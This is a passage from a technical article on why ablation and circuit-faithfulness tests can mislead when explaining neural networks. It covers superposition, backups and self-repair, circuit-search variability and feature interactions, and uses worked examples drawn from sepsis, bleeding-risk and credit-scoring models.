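The commenter on the nonsense task proposes a harder test for circuits. After the tester chooses which parts to keep, an adversarial search looks for the combination of remaining parts that does the most harm when frozen. A faithful circuit should keep working whichever of these parts are frozen, while one that depends on cancelling errors should fail once some of those errors are missing. Freezing random subsets of the remaining parts takes less compute and also works for input features. A lender could test a vendor's explanation this way by leaving the two stated reasons unchanged, replacing a different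 random half of the other fields on each run, and checking whether the refusal holds.

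## Why the test misleads in dense models

The scorecard is easy to ablate because each of its three terms does one job that no other term does. A dense neural network may not work like that. Training may spread one piece of evidence over many neurons, store several pieces in the same neuron, or compute the same piece twice. Any of these can spoil an ablation test, even when the tester has chosen the replacement value well.

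### Evidence spread over many neurons

Suppose the lender replaces its scorecard with a neural network that gives our applicant the same log-odds. Her card utilisation still contributes 1.8, but this is now split equally among 1,000 neurons. Ablating one neuron lowers her log-odds by 0.0018, and her probability of default is still 0.832. A tester who ablates the neurons one at a time will conclude that none of them matters, although together they are the main reason for the refusal.

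Searching for a circuit doesn't help much. Each neuron kept adds 0.1% to recovery, so recovering 95% of the utilisation signal takes 950 of the 1,000 neurons. Any 950 will do, so listing the neurons the search kept doesn't explain the signal.

Real networks are probably less even than this, but a modest imbalance changes little. If 50 neurons carried half the signal and the other 950 shared the rest equally, 50% recovery would take 50 neurons and 95% recovery would take 905. A circuit's size therefore means little unless the tester also reports the recovery at which the search stopped.

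Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda described this as a general obstacle in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). Interpretable features are typically combinations of very many neurons, and circuits built from those neurons can become too large to analyse. Input features can have the same problem. A patient's kidney disease may appear in dozens of diagnosis codes, prescriptions and laboratory results, and if a model uses a little information from each, ablating any one will barely change the risk score.

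### Several concepts in one neuron

Superposition causes a different error. For example, a hypothetical sepsis model stores three signs in two neurons. Each patient has exactly one of the signs, and all three are equally common.

| Patient's sign | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High lactate | 1 | 0 |
| Fever | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Low blood pressure | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The next layer computes a reading for each sign by multiplying the two activations by that sign's row of the table, adding the results and replacing any negative total with zero. For a patient with only a fever, the fever reading is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The other two totals are each −0.5, so those readings are zero. Two neurons can therefore store three signs without error, as long as no patient has more than one.

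Both neurons have a mean of zero. Freezing neuron 1 at its mean removes the lactate reading in patients with high lactate, so a tester who looked only at those patients would call neuron 1 the lactate neuron. But the same ablation also removes a quarter of the fever reading in patients with a fever and a quarter of the blood pressure reading in patients with low blood pressure. Freezing neuron 2 is worse because it can add a sign that the patient doesn't have. In a patient with a fever, it cuts the fever reading to 0.25 and raises the blood pressure reading from zero to 0.25.

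Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured this kind of mixing in a model that handles real sentences. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each layer's feed-forward block. Only eight of these can be active at a time, which pushes each neuron to specialise. Unlike the weight-sparse models described earlier, this model has sparse activity but dense weights.

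They then trained a block of 1,024 ordinary neurons to reproduce the output of one of these wide blocks. Each original neuron was represented mainly by about 20 new ones, and most of each new neuron's activity came from about 150 originals. One new neuron combined four unrelated functions, including ones for body parts after the word "own" and time expressions after "upon". A tester would have to ablate about 20 neurons to remove one original concept from the compressed block, and each of those neurons also helps represent many other concepts. These counts are based on which neurons are active together, so they don't show how much each ablation would change the output.

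### Backups and self-repair

A network can also contain backups, as in the sepsis alarm that either high lactate or low blood pressure could set off. Suppose the output is max(*A*, *B*), the larger of two components that each equal 1 on this case and have a mean of 0.5. Ablating either one alone leaves the output at 1, but ablating both lowers it to 0.5.

In self-repair, a later component becomes active only when an earlier one fails, whereas both components in that example are always active. Suppose *A* normally passes on all of a lactate signal of 1, while a later component *B* reads lactate by another route and adds 60% of whatever *A* leaves out. In normal use *A* leaves nothing out, so *B* is always zero. Freezing *A* at its mean of 0.5 leaves a gap of 0.5, and *B* adds 0.3. The output falls to 0.8, so the tester records an effect of 0.2, although *A* was supplying 0.5 more than its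 average.

Ablating *B* alone has no effect, because its value never varies in normal use. Self-repair is therefore hard to find by ranking components, since a tester who ablates only the highest-scoring ones together will never pair *A* with *B*.

Researchers have observed self-repair, sometimes called the Hydra effect, in several families of language models. It is usually partial and varies from prompt to prompt. It also occurs in models trained without dropout, so training with neurons disabled can't be its only cause.

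Korznikov and colleagues' model provides real examples of backups. For 16 short prompts, they searched for the smallest set of neurons that kept at least 95% of the probability the full model gave to its predicted next word, with all other neurons set to zero. Then they did the reverse, setting only the chosen neurons to zero. Zero is a reasonable replacement here, since nearly all the neurons are at zero at any given moment. Four of the prompts show how far the two tests can disagree:

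| Predicted word | Neurons needed to keep 95% | Probability left after deleting them | Circuit size at which deletion leaves 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| mirror | 3 | 90.5% | Not reached with 50 |
| read | 10 | 59.6% | Not reached with 50 |
| eat | 11 | 19.8% | 11 |
| cry | 15 | 0.9% | 3 |

The percentages are shares of the full model's probability. The circuit for "eat" looks like a good explanation, especially since deleting 11 random neurons left 99.8%. For "mirror", three neurons are enough to produce the word, but deleting them hardly affects the prediction. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to redundant pathways. "Cry" is the opposite case, in which deleting three neurons ruins the prediction but reproducing it takes 15.

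The choice of scale exaggerates the result for "mirror". The full model gave the word a probability of 99.9%, which is a log-odds of about 6.9. Deleting the three neurons reduced the log-odds to about 2.2, which is a probability of about 90%. The other pathways were strong enough to preserve the prediction, but the three neurons still contributed a lot.

The same experiment produced recoveries above 1. With 20 neurons, eight of the 16 circuits gave the predicted word a higher probability than the full model did. For "The cat saw a mouse and started to", the full model gave "chase" 81.5% and the circuit gave it about 91%. The neurons outside the circuit were, on balance, pushing the word's probability down, and the circuit left them out. If a credit circuit did this, it would omit the evidence in the applicant's favour and overstate her risk. (Korznikov and colleagues divide one probability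 by the other without first subtracting the fully ablated model's, so their scores are not exactly the recovery defined earlier.)

### OpenAI's weight-sparse experiment

If dense weights encourage spreading and superposition, a network with few connections should have smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues tested this in November 2025. In each of their 20 tasks, the model is given some Python code and two ways to continue it. In one task, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply the list is nested.

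The circuit search gives every node in the network an on-off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a block reads from or writes to the values passed between layers. Switching a node off freezes it at its mean over the model's general training data. An optimiser adjusts the switches to reduce both task errors and the number of nodes left on. The final circuit is the smallest one found that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation.

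The 16-fold gap in circuit size between sparse and dense models of equal overall ability held at other target losses too. Part of the gap may come from how Gao and colleagues measure size, which is mainly by counting edges, the nonzero weights between nodes in the circuit. In a dense model almost every possible connection has a nonzero weight, so a dense circuit would have more edges than a sparse circuit with the same number of nodes.

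Ablating the circuits themselves made performance collapse. This is evidence against a complete backup elsewhere in the network, which would have kept performance up.

The circuits were also simple enough to predict a mistake that nobody had noticed. The circuit for nested lists detects opening brackets, averages the result over the preceding code, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. If the model works this way, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A circuit that had passed the ablation test only because errors cancelled would have been unlikely to predict this.

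The circuit sizes and scores are less impressive than they first appear, partly because they took so much tuning. Gao and colleagues ran the search 256 times with different settings for every combination of model and task, and they report that early results were generally poor and improved dramatically by the end. They applied the same procedure to the dense models, so the tuning doesn't obviously bias the comparison. But a hospital that pruned its own network once, with default settings, could get a much larger circuit and conclude that the network was more tangled than it is.

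Gao and colleagues also recalibrated the pruned models' output before scoring it, fitting a scale and a shift to the final scores because the models' confidence was often badly off. Suppose a circuit always scores the right continuation higher, but only by 0.5 in log-odds. Its loss is 0.47, far above the target. Multiplying its scores by four raises the log-odds to 2 and lowers the loss to 0.13, so the circuit passes. A pass therefore shows that the circuit distinguishes the two answers, but not that it reproduces the full model's confidence. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether recalibration is justified in general. It would be hard to defend in a test of a credit model, where the difference between a 20% and a 60% risk of default decides the application.

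Gao and colleagues also rescaled two values by hand when they simplified the nested-list circuit, and found redundancy even in a weight-sparse model. Two successive attention layers write nearly the same information about nesting depth to the same place. Zeroing the second layer's contribution raised the loss on general code by 0.004 per token, but replacing it with a rescaled copy of the first layer's contribution raised the loss by only 0.0007. The second layer mostly amplifies the first, but an ordinary ablation would make it look important in its own right because the signal is too weak without it. Gao and colleagues warn that rescaling is powerful and can hide superposition if researchers use it freely.

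Sparse models need extra computing, so a vendor is unlikely to rebuild a large product as one. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" at each layer that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string, and sent the change across the bridge, the dense model's probability of closing with the other mark rose steeply. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used four-layer models and nodes that the researchers chose by hand, and the researchers call the results preliminary. Nobody could yet use a bridge to certify an explanation of an existing dense credit model.

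### Small circuits in ordinary language models

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a paper from January 2026, gives evidence that circuits in dense models can be small. It studied Llama 3.1 8B, a dense language model from Meta, on a grammar task in which the model has to prefer, for instance, "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". With mean ablation, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect recovery, and ablating those neurons removed nearly the whole effect. If thousands of neurons had shared the signal equally, no set of 200 could have done this.

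Earlier studies found much larger circuits partly because many of them ablated entries of a feed-forward block's output vector. The block computes the activations of its neurons and then mixes them into that vector. Ablating the neurons themselves, before the mixing, gave circuits about 100 times smaller. Switching from integrated gradients, which were noisy, to an attribution method called RelP closed most of the remaining gap between neurons and the features of sparse autoencoders. RelP holds the network's nonlinear steps fixed while computing a single gradient, and it picked out the important neurons more reliably. So a circuit may be large because the tester ablated the wrong units or ranked them badly, rather than because the model spreads its evidence widely.

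The finding is about circuits on one narrow task with two possible answers. It covers only neurons, because the test froze the neurons outside the circuit but left the attention heads working normally. The count of 200 neurons therefore can't be compared with the circuit sizes in Gao and colleagues' study, which include attention. The finding does show that a dense network can have a compact circuit for a simple distinction.

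A compact circuit may still be only one of many. In *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for every small circuit they could find in Qwen3-1.7B, a dense language model. They worked with 476 coarser components: 448 attention heads and 28 feed-forward blocks. The model answered multiple-choice questions in ten subjects on which it did well. To test a candidate circuit, they replaced the activation of each component outside it with that component's activation on another question in the same subject. The circuit passed if its next-word distribution diverged from the full model's by no more than a fifth as much as when they replaced every component.

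The search found about nine different circuits per subject. Removing any single component from a circuit made it fail. One subject had 14 circuits with a median size of 55 components. Together they used 189 components, only seven of which appeared in all 14. In the other two subjects whose circuits the paper maps, 15 of 230 components and 10 of 136 appeared in every circuit. A tester who stopped after one search would have presented about 55 components as the explanation, with no way of knowing that most of them were replaceable.

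Some of this variety may come from overfitting to the questions used in the search. Circuits had to close at least 80% of the gap between the fully replaced model and the full model on those questions. On new questions from the same subjects, no method in the comparison closed more than 42% of the gap on average. Two circuits that both work on a small set of questions may rely on different quirks of that set, in which case their differences are weak evidence about whether the model has backups.

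The study also found that adding components to a working circuit can make it fail. The added component may work against the answer while the component that normally offsets it is still missing. Naming more components is therefore not always the cautious choice. Tsui and colleagues searched for circuits that were enough to produce the answer. They did not test whether later components change their activity when an earlier one is removed, so their results are evidence of redundancy but not of self-repair.

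### What clearer neurons would change

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published the newest challenge to superposition, an essay titled *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay argues that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the evidence that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. One famous neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata now thinks it responds to a pointed, V-shaped outline that both share with fox faces and some flames.

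The essay's main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of the model that Tsui and colleagues studied. The audit treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. For the older GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning. In 2023, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the essay an important update but points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. They describe different models, and the tools had also changed.

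Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and some of its examples still look mixed to him. The definition matters for ablation because removing a neuron with one main function also removes any small offshoots of that function, and in some cases those may be what changes the output. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a technical paper is due to follow.

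In November 2026, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reported a related finding, that a single neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This would make ablating a neuron on a single case easier to interpret, because the tester would usually be removing only one concept, even if the neuron stood for something else on another case.

Neither finding removes the other two problems. A thousand neurons could each have a clear meaning and still carry only a thousandth of the signal, and a neuron with one function can have a backup with the same function. Korznikov and colleagues' model is an example. Its neurons averaged 0.866 on an automated test of how well a short description of a neuron predicts when it is active, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model of equal ability and 0.5 for guessing. Yet the model still predicted "mirror" without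 the three neurons that were enough to produce that prediction. Nanda makes a similar point, that knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't settle what several of them do together.

None of this evidence covers a whole task that lenders or hospitals care about. Cammarata and Anthropic describe neurons, the January paper and OpenAI describe circuits for choices between two words or symbols, and Tsui and colleagues describe circuits for sets of exam questions. A model that predicts default from hundreds of fields might be more tangled than any of these, or less tangled.

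### Telling the failures apart

Ablating parts in groups exposes most of these failures, provided that the tester compares the joint fall with the separate ones. For two parts,

$$I = \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

where each Δ is the fall in output when the tester ablates the parts named. The examples above give different patterns:

| Arrangement | Fall from *A* | Fall from *B* | Fall from both | *I* |
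|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 1,000 neurons sharing a signal of 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Backup: max(*A*, *B*) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Self-repair | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Both needed: min(*A*, *B*) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A positive *I* means that each part was compensating for the removal of the other. The tester should calculate *I* in log-odds, because the conversion to probability is nonlinear and can create false positives. The scorecard only adds its terms together, so *I* for utilisation and enquiries is exactly zero in log-odds, but it is 0.033 in probability.

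Testing every pair is practical for a loan application with 30 fields, which has 435 pairs. The 476 components in the Qwen3 study form 113,050 pairs, and backups can involve three or more parts. For input features, the tester can ablate a different random half of the fields on each run. Each run has about a one in four chance of removing both fields in a given pair, so the chance that 20 runs never remove both is about 0.3%. Ablating half of a network's components would usually destroy its output, so it makes more sense to ablate smaller groups of components, such as one layer at a time or those whose activations rise and fall together.

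If recovery climbs slowly and steadily as the circuit grows, and random sets of the same size do about as well, the ranking is little better than chance. A model that spreads its evidence over many parts would produce this pattern, but the tester should try another attribution method and other units before concluding that it does, because both mattered a lot in Llama.

A high score on both recovery and the reverse check is a warning sign of a backup. Searching again with the first circuit ablated may reveal it. If recovery is above 1, the tester can ablate only the omitted parts and see whether the output rises. If it does, those parts pushed the output toward the other answer, and an explanation that leaves them out is incomplete.

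When the tester ablates an earlier component, self-repair changes the activations in later layers. To measure the repair, the tester records the later components' activations on the intact case, then ablates the earlier component again while holding the later ones at the recorded values. In the lactate example, the output then falls by 0.5 instead of 0.2, and the difference of 0.3 is the repair. The original test correctly measures how much the output falls when *A* fails, but it understates what *A* was contributing before.

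Superposition is easy to miss if the tester looks only at the cases the explanation is about. Gao and colleagues checked what activates their circuits' nodes across all the training data, and found that only some nodes kept the meaning they had on the task. A hospital could check what else activates a supposed lactate neuron, and whether ablating it changes the scores of patients with normal lactate by amounts that depend on their other signs.

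A vendor who offers a single circuit should also repeat the search from different random starting points and report how often each component appears. In the Qwen3 subject with 14 circuits, this would have separated the seven components found in every circuit from the 182 missing from at least one. Only those seven didn't depend on which circuit the search found, but they are not a full explanation, since a typical circuit needed about 55 components.

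## Why the test misleads on complex tasks

OpenAI's closing-quote circuit and the 200-neuron grammar circuit both come from tasks in which a language model chooses between two answers. It is much harder to define what a model does when it uses ten years of hospital records to estimate a patient's risk of dying. An ablation test of such a model can mislead even if each neuron has only one function and no other neuron can take over that function.

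### The test data define the task

In the closing-quote task, one earlier character determines the answer. The tester knows which mark is right and can make a comparison prompt by changing only that character. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, uses both the known answer and the comparison prompt. It measures how strongly a model prefers the right answer for the original prompt over the right answer for the altered one, and calculates recovery from that preference.

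The hospital model has neither a known correct answer for each patient nor a clean comparison case. A patient will either die or survive, so a risk estimate of 12% is neither right nor wrong for that patient. The tester can measure how far the estimate moves, but not whether it has moved away from the correct answer. To remove heart failure from a record, the tester also has to decide what to do with the patient's water tablets, heart scans and emergency admissions. Leaving them in creates a strange record, and taking them out tests much more than heart failure.

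The choice of comparison prompt changes what the test measures, even in simple language tasks. Mueller and colleagues use sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should end with "Mary". If the comparison prompt replaces one of the names with a random name, the circuit only has to rank the right name above a random one, which is a different task from producing the right name.

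The result of mean ablation also depends on which group supplies the average, as the comparison with approved applicants showed. The choice of group can hide a feature completely. Being on a ventilator may add a lot to the model's log-odds of death for a patient, but if the average comes from intensive-care patients who are all ventilated, ablating that field doesn't change the patient's prediction.

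Existing benchmarks contain nothing like the hospital task. The four tasks in *MIB* all have a right answer: completing sentences with names, adding and subtracting, answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and answering school science questions. Mueller and colleagues also point out that a model generally has to be good at a task before an analysis of how it does the task is informative. GPT-2 Small gets 92% of the name sentences right but only 3% of the science questions, so it can't be used to study the more realistic task.

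### How far the scores move

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-tested three circuits published by other researchers. The first, in GPT-2, completes the name sentences. The second, in a four-layer model, predicts which variable comes next in the written description of a Python function. The third, in the larger Pythia 2.8B, recalls which sport an athlete plays.

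They identify six choices that a tester has to make:

- how finely to divide the model into parts
- whether to ablate components, the connections between them or whole paths from input to output
- which replacement value to use
- whether to treat word positions separately
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a run on an altered prompt
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

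Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations.

The researchers who found the name circuit had reported that it kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. They froze the components outside the circuit at their means and kept track of word positions. Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time:

| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of components | Substantially higher |
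| Use values from another prompt instead of the mean | Lower |
| Treat all word positions alike | Lower |
| Average over more prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

Some combinations scored above 100% and others scored below zero. The original researchers had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular word positions, so the fairest test of their hypothesis is to ablate all other connections. The median score on that test was well over 100%.

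A tester can't correct for these choices by learning which ones are strict, because the same choice can raise one circuit's score and lower another's. Keeping track of word positions raised the name circuit's score but lowered the Python circuit's. Ablating connections raised the name circuit's score, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that the component-level test was looser. Keeping every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, instead of only those the search had selected, raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

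The sports circuit shows how the replacement value can set the floor of the scale. There are three possible sports, so a model with no information should be right a third of the time, and that is roughly what happened when Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model. When they used values from a prompt about another athlete, accuracy fell to 0%, because that athlete always played a different sport. The circuit scored 0% on this version too. (Its discoverers had wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit, so the result doesn't refute them.)

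Knowing the true algorithm does not settle these disagreements because, as Miller and colleagues conclude, "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." They studied tiny networks whose weights come from a program that a person wrote, so the algorithm is known exactly. One network calculates the share of characters so far that are the letter x. A connection in this network carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit under that test, but it can be left out if the test replaces its values with those from another input, which preserves the information. Three search methods had seemed to miss the true circuit in earlier work, but all three found it perfectly once the test and the search used the same kind of replacement.

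### Replications and newer benchmarks

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) used Miller and colleagues' software to vary seven settings together, on GPT-2 Small and the name sentences. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the study's threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator, such as "early layers, distributed" or "late layers, sparse".

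Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour to the model's early layers, and the next most common (28%) to the late layers. Requiring everyone to use the same output measure, the most influential of the seven choices, reduced the disagreement only to 59%.

Careful analysts would probably disagree less than the 73% figure implies. A third of the statements came from circuits of ten connections, which completed only about half the sentences correctly, so few analysts would report one as an explanation. Much of the disagreement also comes from differences in circuit size. The largest circuits, with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, all led to the same statement. But among circuits of equal size, from 20 to 2,000 connections, statements still differed 34% to 58% of the time. Mahale studied one model and one task,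 and had planned but not yet run a replication on a second model.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* found that changing only the test prompts can change which circuit the search finds. It redrew the prompts at random 100 times and repeated the search each time, on three models and three tasks. On average, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of the connections that appeared in either one. Circuits were less stable in a model with a billion parameters than in GPT-2 Small. The paper tentatively suggests 80% as the minimum overlap for calling a circuit stable. It also warns that all three tasks follow fairly clear linguistic rules, and that instability may look different on fuzzier tasks.

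*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on *MIB*, describes progress on the benchmark tasks. Two strategies worked particularly well, combining several search methods and filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. Filtering may work poorly in medicine. A component that responds to a rare drug reaction contributes a great deal, but only for a few patients, so the filter could remove it as unstable.

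### Averages that no case matches

If a circuit or set of features has a recovery of 1.6 on half of the patients and 0.4 on the other half, its mean recovery is 1.0, a perfect score, even though it does not reproduce the model's output for any patient.

Suppose the full model gives every patient log-odds of −1 (a 27% risk) and the fully ablated model gives −3 (5%). The explanation alone gives half of the patients log-odds of 0.2 (55%) and the rest −2.2 (10%). The mean is still −1, so a hospital that read only the mean recovery would believe that it had a complete account of the model.

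This pattern is likely when patients get the same score for different reasons. One patient's 12% may come from kidney disease and age, and another's from repeated falls and weight loss. An explanation that overstates the first pair of factors and understates the second can still look right on average.

The name circuit has the same problem on a far simpler task. Miller and colleagues found that even when they kept the test method the same, the middle half of the circuit's scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit did systematically better when the sentence mentioned the two people in one order than in the other. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

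Some of the spread comes from the model itself, so a better method wouldn't remove it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* calculated exact effects for single connections in GPT-2 Small, one prompt at a time. A connection's effect typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. A popular fast approximation often gave a standard deviation larger than the mean, which makes the model look more erratic than it is.

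The simplest fix is to measure each case's distance from 1 before averaging. In the example above, every patient is 0.6 away, so the average distance is 0.6 and the failure is obvious. Mueller and colleagues use a similar distance to penalise circuits that overshoot as well as those that fall short, but they apply it across circuit sizes. To detect a circuit that overshoots on some patients and undershoots on others, the tester needs to measure the distance for each patient. A histogram of recoveries would also show two groups, and the tester could then look at what the patients in each group have in common.

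### Several explanations can pass

Even when an explanation scores well on every case, other explanations may pass the same test, as with the circuits in Qwen3. Statisticians call a question non-identifiable when several answers fit the available evidence equally well, no matter how much of it there is.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves that this can happen in a model with two components. In a sepsis version of its example, components *A* and *B* each copy whether the patient's lactate is high, and the alarm sounds if either is on. The possible circuits are *A* alone, *B* alone, both, or neither. The tester sets everything outside the circuit to zero and compares the alarm with the full model's. The first three circuits all match the full model on every patient.

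Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't determine whether to choose *A* alone or *B* alone, because they are equally small. No other rule that treats the two components alike does either, since swapping them leaves the model unchanged.

The tester can settle it with a different kind of test, switching *A* on in a patient with normal lactate. The real alarm then sounds. If "*B* alone" were the right explanation, *A* would be irrelevant and the alarm would stay silent, so that explanation fails. Switching *B* on rules out "*A* alone" in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both components. The paper also shows that, when some explanation is exactly right, adding tests can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. A vendor who reports fewer tests may therefore rule out fewer rival explanations.

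This agrees with a suggestion in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) that many circuits may reproduce a model's behaviour, but one that is also complete should be relatively unique. But complete circuits are hard to find. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and it typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which components to switch on. This is partly because, as *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues, tests that change one thing at a time handle independently sufficient causes badly.

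Exhaustive searches of tiny networks have found many incompatible circuits that were both faithful and minimal. "Which Circuit is it?", an online series from 2026, examines ways to choose between such candidates. Its fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, notes that interventions had helped to separate them and uses counterfactual comparisons to look for a more definite answer.

Circuits that look different may still describe the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied only how common the words were in a copying task. The 75 circuits it found in five models differed in structure, but connections that a search had selected for rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared across most of the word groups kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests can detect a difference in computation, as they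 did when the researchers trained small networks to follow two different rules.

Mahale reached the opposite conclusion about the name circuits. Whether one circuit completed a sentence correctly was almost unrelated to whether another did (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the smallest circuits were close to guessing, and guesses don't correlate. The most accurate circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of sentences, so the low kappa mainly reflects that they made their few mistakes on different sentences.

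The two studies also differ in that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changed the words and kept the search method, while Mahale changed the method. A hospital with two circuits for its sepsis model can run the first study's check by testing each circuit on the patients used to find the other. If both circuits work on both groups of patients, the difference between them may not matter.

### Can several explanations be true at once?

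A defender of ablation tests might reply that several explanations can pass without competing, because they can be true at different levels. A lender's model may have rejected an applicant because her credit cards were near their limits, because a certain group of neurons was active, and because most people with similar files in the training data had defaulted.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose. But it holds that there is a fact about which explanation is best once the tester has fixed the questions an explanation must answer, the form it may take and the measure of error. If several tie, the tester should report all of them. The paper adds that someone who believes a network runs one true algorithm needs to follow the same steps, because they still need evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from the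 alternatives.

The reply doesn't cover explanations that conflict at the same level. "Early layers" and "late layers" are competing answers to the same question about GPT-2. In the sepsis example, "*A* alone" and "*B* alone" make opposite predictions about what happens when *A* switches on, so they can't both be right.

It also leaves open who chooses the purpose. The paper concedes that its approach doesn't stop researchers from picking questions that favour a particular explanation, and asks only that they disclose the choice. Disclosure may be enough among researchers, who can object, but a refused applicant usually wants to know what to change. Two explanations might tie on the lender's test even though one would lead her to pay down her cards and the other to stop applying for credit. If only one of these steps would have changed the decision, the test has failed by scoring the explanations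 equally, and the applicant is the one harmed.

### Features that matter only together

All of this assumes that the right explanation is among the candidates, which may not be true if an explanation has to be a ranking of single features.

Take two invented models of bleeding risk. In the first, the blood thinner warfarin and a certain antibiotic are dangerous only in combination. In the second, each drug adds its own risk. The table shows what they add to the log-odds of a bleed:

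| Drugs in the record | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Warfarin only | 0 | 1 |
| Antibiotic only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

For a patient on both drugs, with a patient on neither as the reference input, each drug has a Shapley value of 1 in both models. The explanations are identical, but the models imply different advice, because stopping the antibiotic removes all of the added risk in the first model and only half of the added log-odds in the second.

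A deletion curve does distinguish the models, since the added log-odds fall from 2 straight to 0 in the first and from 2 to 1 to 0 in the second. But both possible rankings of the two drugs get the same score, and neither expresses the rule "only in combination". A better attribution method or replacement value wouldn't solve this, because it would still produce a ranking.

Interactions can also cause important features to be ranked as unimportant. Suppose a model adds 1 to the log-odds when a record contains a diabetes diagnosis or diabetes medication but not both, because either mismatch suggests poor care. It adds nothing for a patient with both or for the reference patient, who has neither. Adding the diagnosis to the reference record before the medication raises the log-odds by 1, and adding it after the medication lowers them by 1. These effects average to zero, and the same is true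 for the medication, so both features have Shapley values of zero. They therefore rank at the bottom, even though ablating either one alone raises the patient's predicted risk.

To express such rules, the explanation has to name the combination. The tester can then check it with the measure *I*, used above to detect backups, which is −2 for warfarin and the antibiotic in the first model and zero in the second. A hospital record has too many combinations to test them all, so the tester will usually have to start from known drug interactions and similar medical knowledge. Even then, a combination that the model treats as dangerous may occur in only a dozen patients, too few to noticeably change an average over thousands of cases.

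## Evidence from credit models

To turn an attribution into an adverse action notice, a lender groups the features, ranks them and puts the top few into words. Ablation tests of credit models have mostly examined the ranking.

### From a score to reasons

Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, describe how a lender chooses the reasons it gives an applicant. The lender first finds the features that most worsened the applicant's score relative to a comparison group, then maps them to "reason codes", which are short standard phrases such as "length of employment". US rules discourage giving more than four reasons, so a lender whose model has hundreds of features has to leave out or merge most of them.

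The lending company Upstart describes its method in *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*. It sums the SHAP values of similar features, ranks the groups by how much they hurt the applicant, and adds a direction, so that the notice can read "high balances" instead of "balances".

Grouping features can change how the reasons rank. Suppose the scorecard recorded card enquiries and car-loan enquiries separately, and each added 0.5 to our applicant's log-odds. If ranked separately, both would fall below debt-to-income, which adds 0.8. Together they add 1.0, which would make enquiries her second reason again.

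Grouping fields can also hide which one matters. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) computes exact Shapley values for six blocks of related fields, which takes 64 runs of the model for each comparison applicant. The paper warns that exact values don't show that the comparison group is appropriate, or which field belongs in the notice. A large share for revolving credit could come from high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit, and ablating the whole block wouldn't show which.

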